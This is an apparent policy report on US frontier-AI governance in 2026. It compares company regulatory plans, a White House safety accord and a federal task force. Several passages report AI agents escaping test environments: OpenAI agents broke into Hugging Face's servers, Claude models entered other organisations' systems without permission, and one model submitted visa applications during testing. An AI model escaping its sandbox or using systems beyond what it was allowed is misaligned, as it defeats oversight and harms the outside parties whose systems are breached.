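In mid-September Anthropic's chief executive went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. His second was the escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's servers, which showed him what a badly aligned group of agents would try to do. He worried that in six to twelve months such a group could take over computers across the entire internet.

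That timescale is a personal judgement, and a good deal depends on it. Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety research before models reached critical levels of capability. He proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees, much as some banks have supervisors working on site. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
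- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination among companies would be "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. In its June blueprint, OpenAI had also asked for legal certainty so that developers could collaborate on safety.

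On 30 November, Amodei set out principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He repeated the call for embedded evaluators and added "speed limits" on self-improvement, under which a company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. According to a Reuters comparison relayed in *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic's own waiting period was 14 days. A company that waits alone falls behind its rivals, which may explain the difference. Because its own wait is shorter, Anthropic hasn't yet shown that a developer can work under the rule it wants, though it did delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

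### Google: a regulator modelled on finance

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, modeled partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces binding rules for its members. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and can overrule it.

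Google suggested that the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could supervise FARO. The Treasury has experience with the finance industry and already had a leading role under Trump's June order, but Google did not say which department it preferred.

Google's best argument for FARO is that a private body could pay AI experts high market salaries, and its employees could also get security clearances. The obvious danger is that the companies would regulate themselves in their own interest. FARO's board would include independent directors and industry representatives, but Google didn't say which group would have the majority.

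Before releasing a materially new frontier model, a developer would attest to FARO that it had followed its own published safety framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk. Professional auditors would check each year whether the company had followed the framework. The company could respond to problems before the auditors finished their report, which would go to FARO in confidence. At first, as under the state laws, a company could comply by following a weak framework. Google expected FARO to adopt substantive standards later, after which auditors could examine the models themselves.

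It is unclear how much of Google's plan would be compulsory. FARO is supposed to have binding rules like FINRA's, but Google's own summary, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), calls the audits "voluntary". The plan also addresses fewer dangers than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Its standard for a frontier model would cover cyberattack and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not whether a model might escape control or speed up AI research.

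### Meta: early access, no waiting period

In June, Meta was the only major developer without a federal testing agreement, though it expected to sign one soon, according to The Next Web (2026). On 10 August its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published his own plan, *The Future is for Everyone*. He argued that putting AI under the control of a few institutions was itself dangerous and that "balance of power" was the foundation of safety.

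Zuckerberg preferred "close proactive collaboration" with the government to "a rigid process and review timeline", TechCentral.ie reported. Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race* quotes his proposal that companies instead share "intermediate training checkpoints", saved versions of a model still in training, and commit technical resources to protecting critical infrastructure. Meta's independent board would approve the company's safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

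Early access gives officials more time to repair important systems if they learn during training that a model is becoming good at cyberattack. But an unfinished model may lack abilities the final one will have, and developers usually add many of their safeguards late. Officials had asked companies for nearly finished models that summer, and they could reasonably want early access as well.

Zuckerberg argued against a waiting period because slowing American releases "even by a month" could help foreign competitors. Axios reported that he believes a technological lead can be a matter of weeks. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had estimated that China was seven to eight months behind. If so, a month would matter much less. Delaying a release also doesn't stop a developer from using the model internally to build the next one, so it may reduce sales without slowing technical progress much.

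Like every developer that sold AI, Meta had a business reason to dislike reviews. Platformer noted that Meta's other requests closely matched its interests. Meta wanted fewer restrictions on training data, which would help it against lawsuits from creators, and legal protection for distillation, which means training a model on the output of another company's better model.

### The four plans side by side

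The Meta column draws on the accounts above and on *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), a comparison that Tech Policy Press published on 2 November. A dash means these sources contain no proposal on the subject.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI before release; certified assessors periodically | The developer, then an independent evaluator | The developer; officials get early access to some models | The developer; officials get versions still in training |
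| Who can stop a release | Only the developer | The developer, and possibly an agency or a court | The developer; FARO's power is unclear | The developer |
| Audits | Yearly, by an outside firm | Evaluator publishes a review of the risk report | Yearly, on procedures, confidential | – |
| Incident reporting | Compulsory, no deadline given | Compulsory within 15 days | Part of a national framework, no details | Cooperation with law enforcement |
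| Liability | No blanket protection | Compliance gives no immunity | – | – |
| Preemption of state laws | Yes, once a federal framework exists | Only where a strong federal law takes over | Federal lead on national security, no explicit request | – |
| Open weights | No separate rule | No separate rule | No separate rule | Remove hurdles to release |

Pielemeier and colleagues also included Microsoft, using its 2023 proposal for licences. They concluded that the most consequential disagreement was over whether to slow or stop frontier development, and that Anthropic had the most detailed plan for keeping evaluators independent.

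They write that OpenAI didn't address whether CAISI should be able to halt releases, but the company's June blueprint explicitly rules this out. They probably missed this because their sources for OpenAI were a later policy agenda and an essay by Lehane, not the blueprint. They also note that Google joined a July statement endorsing open-weight models, which its June paper had not singled out for special treatment.

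### One dangerous model under each plan

To compare the plans, suppose that each is fully in force and that a large American company has trained a closed model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. The model's safeguards refuse most requests for an attack, but a skilled outsider can get around them in an afternoon. The company wants to start selling the model in four weeks.

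Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI tests the model, finds the weakness and recommends a fix. The company has to publish the finding and its response, but it can still release the model unchanged. If CAISI is too busy to finish by the deadline, the company can release the model without a finding. Federal agencies couldn't use that model, because OpenAI wanted them to avoid frontier systems without a recognised evaluation. A company with large government contracts would have a reason to wait.

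Under Anthropic's plan, a developer tests its own model and has to publish the results when it releases the model. An independent evaluator examines the safeguards and may conclude that the remaining risk is too high. An agency could then act or ask a court to act. But if Congress adopted all of Anthropic's suggested limits, the agency could do nothing about a dangerous model that both the developer and the evaluator had wrongly judged safe.

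Timing is also a problem. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* lists fines for releasing a badly safeguarded model, a ban on "further covered models" until the developer corrects its violations and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use, but no order simply to hold back a new model before it goes on sale. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the framework as containing "a mechanism for blocking dangerous deployments", so the company presumably intended such an order to be possible. Legislators would need to write it into the law. Without it, the model might go on sale first and face restrictions afterwards, unless an earlier violation had already led to a ban.

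Under Google's plan, a developer would attest that it had followed its own safety framework. That statement could be true even if no skilled outsiders had tested the model, as long as the framework didn't require it. If the developer agreed to take part, it would also give national security agencies early access under Trump's order, which could delay the release by about a month. The yearly audit might later find a procedural failure, but the public wouldn't see the report. Substantive standards would make it more likely that somebody caught the problem in time, though Google didn't say whether FARO could then keep the model off the market.

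Under Meta's plan, officials see early versions of a model and may notice its hacking skills months before it is finished. They can then warn the operators of power grids and hospitals. But the government doesn't get a fixed period to test the finished model, so the release goes ahead on schedule unless the company decides otherwise.

If the company published the model's weights, the plans would differ more. OpenAI's plan would still require a CAISI test before release. Anthropic's restrictions on models already in use would do little, because people would have their own copies. Under Google's plan, the company would make the same attestation as for a closed model. Meta's early warning would be more valuable, since defenders would need as much time as possible before everyone had the model.

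### How far the companies had moved

OpenAI had changed its position most clearly. In March 2025 it wanted testing to be "purely voluntary and optional", with protection from liability and state laws for companies that took part. By June 2026 it supported compulsory tests, audits and incident reports, and opposed blanket protection from liability. It still wanted CAISI as its main contact and a single national rule on frontier models. Its new plan was weaker than the licensing system it had supported in 2023, because a licensing agency could have refused a licence.

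Anthropic's proposals partly returned to its 2023 position of wanting outside tests before release. In its March 2025 submission, it had said any duty to test should depend on the evidence. By June 2026 it no longer thought transparency was enough, as The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported. It also now took a detailed position on state laws and liability.

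Google had opposed a new regulator in 2023 and asked only for voluntary tests in 2025. FARO was therefore a real change, although an industry-funded body is very different from the government agency Google had opposed. The plan's confidential audits would protect the trade secrets Google had worried about in 2025, and the company still wanted other countries to accept American test results automatically.

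Meta's position had changed the least. It still wanted the freedom to release open models and still warned about foreign competitors, but it now offered officials access to models during training.

Mythos is probably one reason three of the companies wanted firmer rules. Another may be that three states had passed or were considering frontier laws, and a federal law could save developers from having to follow several different ones.

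### What the critics found

The most detailed criticism of OpenAI's plan came from the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research group. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) examined what each provision of the blueprint would need in order to work.

Khan's main concern was that federal preemption could end California's law before anything could replace it. Congress could displace state laws in a single vote, but CAISI would need years to develop methods for measuring loss of control or self-improvement. OpenAI's text partly addresses this by calling for preemption only with the "comprehensive federal framework in place". But a framework can be legally in place while CAISI is still hiring, so a careful law would have to say what CAISI must be able to do before state laws lapse.

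Khan also objected to the rule on missed deadlines because it would weaken the testing requirement most when CAISI was busiest. She suggested a limited extension instead of automatic permission. OpenAI could reasonably reply that without a firm deadline, an underfunded agency might delay a harmless model for months. An extension with a fixed end date would largely answer that objection.

She was less sure than OpenAI that the country needed a new industry of certified assessors. The government usually relies on private assessors when it has too much work for its own staff, but there were only about five frontier developers. Government staff could probably start sooner, and wouldn't depend on fees from the companies they assessed. Anthropic's framework had already said that a government evaluator might eventually supplement or replace private ones.

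Khan thought industry's greatest influence might come through the benchmarks. OpenAI wanted CAISI to work with developers on ways to measure self-improvement, using data the developers supplied. If those measurements determine which models count as dangerous, whoever shapes them has a large say in what the law means. Khan accepted that CAISI needed the companies' expertise, but proposed that it publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final decision.

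Smaller companies feared that the largest ones would write rules to suit themselves. Pielemeier and colleagues cite the AI developer Cohere among the competitors that pushed back. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller and open-source labs worried customers would come to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". OpenAI had anticipated the objection, writing that a safety framework should not lock "today's industry structure into law". Khan pointed out that the blueprint did not give the threshold or the cost of compliance, both of which a start-up would need to know.

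In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition made AI more dangerous but doubted that the industry should police itself. He noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was leading the race it wanted to slow, so a slowdown could preserve its lead.

Amodei acknowledged that people had accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. He proposed letting outsiders inspect Anthropic's work and asked governments to hold every frontier developer to the same rule. Both would be odd in a plan designed only to protect Anthropic, though a company can sincerely want a rule that also benefits it. Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the essay, according to Karpf. Yank-Jacobs (2026) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* that Zuckerberg did not join the calls for pacing.

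Fight for the Future (2026), a digital-rights group that has campaigned against Meta's business model, wrote that it "unfortunately" had to agree with Zuckerberg about open source and decentralisation. It rejected his wider vision but wanted open models as a defence against control by oligarchs. That defence depends on other people being able to run the models, so it is an argument for open weights in general, not for trusting Meta's own releases.

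Other critics thought the plans defined danger too narrowly. Khan observed that OpenAI's idea of safety left out privacy, discrimination and fraud. *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (Gondwe, 2026) made a similar objection to Google's plan. Google's answer was that everyday AI products need separate rules, mostly existing laws, because they raise different problems. That division makes sense only if somebody enforces those laws. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, called for a middle way between industry self-regulation and strict approval before release, with civil society represented in the system.

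### The Great American AI Act

In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Like OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans, it included incident reporting, which Khan called the area of broadest agreement between the draft and OpenAI's blueprint. But she warned that defining a reportable incident could take years. Congress had passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials still hadn't settled what counted as an incident.

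Khan read the draft as implying about $100 million a year for CAISI, above the $84 million minimum that Rosen and Covino had recommended. She expected CAISI to spend it mainly on experts, who could earn more in industry, and on classified computers. If the money fell short, CAISI would miss more deadlines, and under OpenAI's plan more models would go on sale without a completed test.

Members of Congress circulate a discussion draft to get comments before they introduce a bill, so it has no legal force. On 30 November Amodei was still offering "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation", which suggests that Congress had not yet enacted this draft or any of the companies' plans.

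## September to December 2026: the White House accord and the task force

Most of what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had proposed in June needed an act of Congress, and Congress could not agree on one. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in late September that consensus was "elusive" and that technology had overtaken an earlier House report on AI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). On 29 September, President Trump and six company leaders signed a pledge, which did not require a vote in Congress.

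### How the accord came about

Three of the six companies had recently disclosed that their models had escaped test environments. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers in July, and Meta had also reported an incident. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

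The idea for a pledge reportedly came from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, cites a source who said Zuckerberg began thinking about it at a White House state dinner the week before. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports that he pitched it at the dinner, held for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it. If so, the text went from idea to signature in about a week, leaving no time for public comment.

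A company leader who writes the text has influenced it more directly than one whose old submission resembles it. But these accounts depend on unnamed people, and outsiders can't tell what officials or the other companies changed without seeing the drafts. Zuckerberg may also have been offering the White House something it already wanted. On the day of the signing, the Vice President praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

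### The four layers

Reporters use two names for the document: the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump posted it on his social media site as one page of text and one of signatures. Companies that train and deploy frontier models would set up four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their makers intend) during training and deployment. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
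2. **An internal checking team.** It makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator.** It assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **An independent committee of the board of directors.** It receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

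The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. According to Mascellino, the text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later.

The design resembles how large companies check their accounts, with internal auditors, outside accountants and an audit committee of the board. Each layer can catch mistakes an earlier one missed. But the company employs or hires everyone involved except the directors, who owe their duties to the company.

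Suppose an auditor finds that a model still in training can escape its test environment. The auditor tells the board committee, which should make sure the company fixes the problem and could delay the model. If the directors allow the release anyway, the accord doesn't require them to tell anyone outside the company, and it gives no official the power to object.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. A company that breaks it risks its reputation and its relationship with the White House, but not a fine or the loss of a licence. Duball notes that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism. Trump told reporters that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with misuse of the models, but that is a different problem from a company failing to check its own work.

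The accord is broader than Trump's June order, which covered only cyber skills and applied only from shortly before release. The accord includes biology and alignment, and it applies during training. METR had asked in 2025 for attention to models that act against their makers, and Rosen and Covino had asked in 2026 for oversight of models before release. The accord at least makes developers responsible for both. It's less clear whether "deployment" includes a company's own staff using a model before customers can buy it.

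### Who signed

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for his AI business. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company, probably because Sam Altman was giving the main speech at its developer conference that day.

News reports name Musk's company differently. Mascellino and Duball list xAI, later reports list SpaceX, and The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) lists the social media platform X. In the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) describe Musk as the founder of xAI, "which is now part of SpaceX", so xAI and SpaceX refer to the same commitment. The News International seems to have confused X with xAI.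 The distinction between xAI and SpaceX could matter for the fourth layer, because the board that has to form a safety committee is presumably SpaceX's, which also oversees the company's rockets.

Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign the accord, Stan reports, although both had signed the 2023 commitments. In December, Microsoft called for compulsory government testing, so not signing doesn't necessarily mean that the two companies wanted less oversight. Nvidia signed, but it earns most of its money from chips, so it probably has less to do under the accord than the other five signatories.

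### How the accord compares with earlier requests

| Request | Who had made it | In the accord? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits or evaluations | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Center for AI Policy | Yes, without a schedule or qualifications |
| Safety oversight by a company's board | Meta | Yes |
| Shared standards | Google, Anthropic | Regular meetings, with no supervising agency |
| Compulsory government tests before release | OpenAI, Microsoft in 2023 | No |
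| Outside power to stop a release | Anthropic, ControlAI | No |
| Published safety findings | OpenAI, Anthropic, Americans for Responsible Innovation | No |
| Compulsory incident reports | OpenAI, Anthropic, Americans for Responsible Innovation | No |
| Limits on the pace of development | Anthropic | No |
| Federal displacement of state laws | OpenAI | No |

The accord is closest to what Meta wanted. Like Zuckerberg's August plan, it has board oversight and no fixed government review, which fits the reports that he drafted the accord. But accounts of his plan mention no outside auditor. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all wanted one in some form, so the accord's third layer, the outside auditor, may be a concession to them.

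OpenAI and Anthropic gave up more, because both had asked in June for legal duties to test models, publish the results and report incidents. Two weeks before the meeting, Amodei had called for companies to slow down. He signed anyway, telling reporters that the accord was only "a start" and that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Zuckerberg also called it a start. David Sacks, who still advised Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. The line about later codifying the steps allowed Amodei to hope for a law, but it didn't commit anyone to writing one.

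People outside the industry disagreed about the voluntary approach. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed a path towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal, who heads Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only "robust legal liability", regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

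### The Super Intelligence Force

At the signing Trump said that he would name about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Four officials lead it:

- **Jay Clayton**, the chair, is the Director of National Intelligence and the new AI czar. He led the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, in Trump's first term.
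- **Andrew Ferguson**, a vice chair, heads the Federal Trade Commission.
- **Scott Kupor**, a vice chair, runs the federal government's personnel office and used to work in Silicon Valley.
- **Emil Michael**, a vice chair, is an undersecretary at the defence department.

The task force also includes the Vice President, the defence and Treasury secretaries and Sacks, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). It has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

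The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. The deadline for its report runs from that date, so the report is due around 12 February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force also agreed to commission a study from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other research with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". Trump's June order did not cover biosecurity or model control.

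*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, took charge of a working group on the accord. Michael got the job of building a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

The members of the task force don't agree on how much oversight AI needs. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, describes two camps:

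- Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the voluntary reviews of new models.
- Sacks and Michael worry that new rules could slow development or reduce competition among frontier companies.

Clayton's job is to bring them together. Michael, who distrusts regulation, is designing the system for reporting incidents. That distrust could lead him to keep the system light enough that companies use it, or so light that it reveals little.

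Kupor told Curi that a fixed set of rules could have unintended consequences as AI changed. That is a good argument against writing test scores or computing thresholds into a statute. It is less persuasive against having a law at all, because Congress can create a duty and let an agency update the details, as Biden's order let the Commerce Department change its reporting thresholds. Kupor suggested that the task force might divide AI regulation among existing agencies, but thought it was too early to know.

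### Whom the task force consults

Kupor planned to start by asking the energy, manufacturing, security and financial services industries for their views. He expected Clayton to stay close to the intelligence agencies, and the whole group to stay in touch with AI companies. In its October announcement, the task force also promised to "engage with frontier model developers" throughout its work. Safety groups, consumer organisations and trade unions don't appear in Curi's account of the plans, although some may well get meetings.

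It is unclear whether the task force has invited written submissions. Curi mentions no call for them. If officials rely on conversations, there will be no public file like the one OSTP released in 2025, and outsiders will be able to compare the February report only with the requests that organisations choose to publish.

### The instruction to report incidents

The task force took its first action before it had formally met. A State Department spokesman said an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications while being tested. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported on 13 October that the task force was telling AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately. Its leaders warned that late notice, poor repairs or "a failure to take responsibility" would "not be tolerated".

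This went further than the accord, which includes no promise to report incidents to anyone. It was closer to what safety advocates had wanted since 2025, and to what OpenAI and Anthropic had recently asked Congress to require. But the task force issued no regulation, so a company that reported late would be defying an instruction from officials instead of breaking a rule with a known penalty. California's SB 53 does set fixed reporting deadlines and fines.

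Companies still had good reason to take the warning seriously, because the Commerce Department had suddenly restricted Anthropic's models in June. The visa case also suggests that officials will learn of some incidents even if the developer does not report them, at least when a model contacts a government office. They are much less likely to learn of an incident that stays inside a company's own network.

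### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force's leaders met the six companies. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding" even after the meeting. The White House published the commitments that evening on a social media account. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

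| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance |

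The dates make the pledge easier to check. By New Year's Day, a journalist could ask each company to name its auditor, and a refusal to answer would be newsworthy. The last commitment is weaker than the others because a company that only aims to hold a meeting can miss the date without breaking the pledge.

Companies have to hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards, so an auditor could start work with no agreed standard to check against. The auditor could help write the standard, but would then be judging controls it had helped design. The standards are "internal", which suggests that each company may set its own. A cautious developer could then fail its own strict standard while a careless developer passed a lenient one.

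Nothing fixes when the auditors must finish their work, as Stan points out. The four layers and the list of deadlines leave several other matters open:

- **Who qualifies.** An accounting firm knows how to check procedures, and a research group such as METR knows how to test models. The accord allows "an auditor or evaluator" without choosing between these jobs.
- **What counts as independent.** The company chooses its auditor and presumably pays it. The accord has no equivalent of the safeguards against lenient evaluators that Anthropic had suggested in June.
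- **What the auditor can see.** An auditor who reads only policies may miss a problem that appears in a model's behaviour or its internal logs.
- **Who reads the result.** The auditor reports to the board committee. The accord contains no promise to show the report to the public or the government.
- **What follows a bad result.** The board should make sure that the company fixes the problem, but the accord sets no time limit and doesn't require the company to hold back the model.

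### Whether securities law could take the place of a penalty

Kupor and other officials have an answer to the complaint that the accord has no teeth. Curi reports that they believe outside audits and direct reports to company boards have severe consequences under securities law, comparable to those of traditional government oversight. Their argument probably runs as follows:

1. An auditor finds that a company's controls don't work and tells the board committee.
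2. The directors can no longer say that they didn't know about the problem.
3. The company nevertheless tells investors that its controls are sound.
4. The problem causes an accident and the share price falls. Investors or the SEC sue, with the auditor's report as evidence.

This is a real risk for publicly traded companies such as Meta and Nvidia. Rules against fraud also apply when a private company sells shares, so they applied to OpenAI, which was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. An audit may therefore lead directors to give safety more attention, even though the accord itself has no penalties for them.

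But securities law protects investors from being misled, and a company can often comply by disclosing a danger without reducing it. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu. That warning may help the company if a shareholder later complains, but it doesn't make any model safer. Victims who never bought shares, such as a hospital that loses its computers to an AI-enabled attack, can't sue as deceived investors.

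The argument also assumes that a company hires a good auditor. A company that never hires one has no damaging report in its files, and a company that hires one for a narrow job will have fewer findings to disclose. Breaking a public promise could still cause legal trouble, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers, but somebody would have to bring the case and show that the broken promise was deceptive.

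Boards also differ in how much they can restrain a chief executive. Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so its independent directors could criticise a release but would find it hard to overrule him for long.

The officials are right that audits make it riskier to hide a known problem. Their comparison of audits with government oversight is much weaker, because a regulator could act before anyone was hurt and on behalf of people who aren't shareholders.

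Lawsuits by people harmed by a model might put more direct pressure on developers. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action under a California computer fraud law over the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs also rely on SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't defend itself by saying its agents acted autonomously. SB 53 is one of the state laws on AI development that the White House asked Congress to override in March.

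### What others asked for in the meantime

Americans for Responsible Innovation published a proposal in October that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) presented it as a way to give Washington a closer look at this work while Clayton's task force decided how the government should deal with developers.

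The accord doesn't list the use of AI in AI research among its dangers, although OpenAI and Anthropic had both wanted developers to test for it. A government that can't see how much of a company's research is done by AI will struggle to tell when progress is speeding up. It would also need that information to enforce Amodei's proposed speed limits, which would make a company wait before using a model to build the next one. Disclosure would burden companies less than a speed limit, but rivals could learn a lot from the details, so a workable rule might have to keep some of them confidential.

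The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, also asked for attention to this stage of development. On 5 October, *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argued that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. The accord's controls during training could help with this, but people outside the companies would have no way to check them.

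Microsoft made the strictest request of any large company that autumn and winter. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), published in December, called for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before their release. The company wanted three kinds of checking, which would become more demanding as the risk grew:

- thorough tests by the developer
- assessment by qualified outsiders
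- government tests for the most serious dangers

The accord covers versions of the first two and omits the third. Microsoft said it included the third because officials have expertise and sensitive data that companies lack. The Frontier Model Forum had made a similar argument in 2025. Microsoft also wanted more checks on who uses powerful models and a discussion of whether to put the most dangerous AI capabilities off limits. It wanted governments to draw on industry's existing practices but keep authority over the requirements. The compulsory tests would apply only to models that define the frontier.

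### The testing centre's independence

A larger role for government testing would depend on CAISSI, the Commerce Department centre formerly called CAISI. On 8 November the Associated Press reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, published by PBS News as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), described CAISSI as an independent division of the department and raised concerns about its independence.

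CAISSI is part of NIST, which the Commerce Secretary oversees, and the Secretary answers to the President, so the centre never had the independence of a court. There are also harmless reasons for closer contact. The task force needs people who understand frontier models, and the centre's test results are of little use if nobody senior reads them.

Informal reporting could let the White House press for a harsher reading of test results from a developer it is on bad terms with, or a gentler one when a favoured company has a launch coming. Informal conversations would also leave few records for outsiders to request under the Freedom of Information Act. The report of the new arrangement is not evidence that anyone has interfered with a test. But Americans for Responsible Innovation had asked in May for rules to keep officials with a conflict of interest out of model reviews, and those rules would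 be harder to apply if staff had a second, unofficial line of command.

The arrangement also matters for OpenAI's June plan, under which the centre couldn't block a release and would rely on the influence of its published findings. Curi reports that by October the Commerce Department was managing the voluntary reviews and had used them for leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. That was closer to the civilian tester OpenAI wanted than the June order had been. But if customers and rival developers come to suspect that the White House can influence the findings, a good result will reassure them less and a company will be able to dismiss a bad one more easily.

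## What research shows about who influences AI policy

Frontier developers got part of what they wanted from the Action Plan in 2025 and from the accord in 2026. The reason may have been their requests, another group's requests, officials' own views, an outside event, or several of these at once.

### Why a match proves little

Nvidia's H20 chip makes a good test, because a developer and an advocacy group made the same request about it. In March 2025 Anthropic and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy both asked the White House for export controls on the H20. In April the administration restricted the chip. At least four accounts fit:

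1. Anthropic persuaded officials with the request it had published in early March.
2. Someone else persuaded them. The institute wanted the same thing, OpenAI had written that controls could expand to chips of this kind, and most of the docket's recommendations on export controls were for stronger ones.
3. Officials already wanted to do it. Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit within the existing limits, so anyone who believed in those limits had a reason to tighten them.
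4. DeepSeek's R1 model, which came out in January, alarmed officials into acting.

We can't tell from the April decision which of these accounts is right, because any of the four would explain it. We can learn a little more from July, when the administration reversed the restriction although Anthropic still wanted it. Anthropic's request was therefore not enough to keep the policy in place, whatever part it had played in creating it. Nvidia wanted to sell the chips and is an obvious possible influence on the reversal, but concluding that it caused the reversal from its motive alone would repeat the original mistake.

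Influence is easier to trace when an observer has drafts from before and after a conversation, or when a policy includes an odd detail that only one group had requested. Timing also helps, as it did in May 2026, when Trump called off the signing within about a day of hearing from three opponents of the order. Observers have no such evidence for most AI policies. Researchers who study federal rules try to get around this by comparing dozens or hundreds of rules, so that the peculiarities of any one case matter less.

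### What commenters tell officials

Companies may also influence policy through what they know. Developers understand their models far better than officials do, and a company that supplied most of the technical information in a debate could steer the result, which scholars call information capture. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran and colleagues looked for signs of it by measuring how much evidence, in the form of citations, each kind of commenter gave federal agencies. They didn't measure whether commenters got the policies they wanted.

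They searched the Federal Register for eight terms, such as "frontier model", and got 208 results. They kept 40 dockets from 10 agencies, all strongly related to AI and all followed by some government response, such as guidance or a report. The dockets held 13,698 comments. The team then removed:

- 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, of which individuals had sent 8,327
- files with little or no readable text, such as images and spreadsheets
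- appendices and other extra attachments
- exact or near copies from mass campaigns

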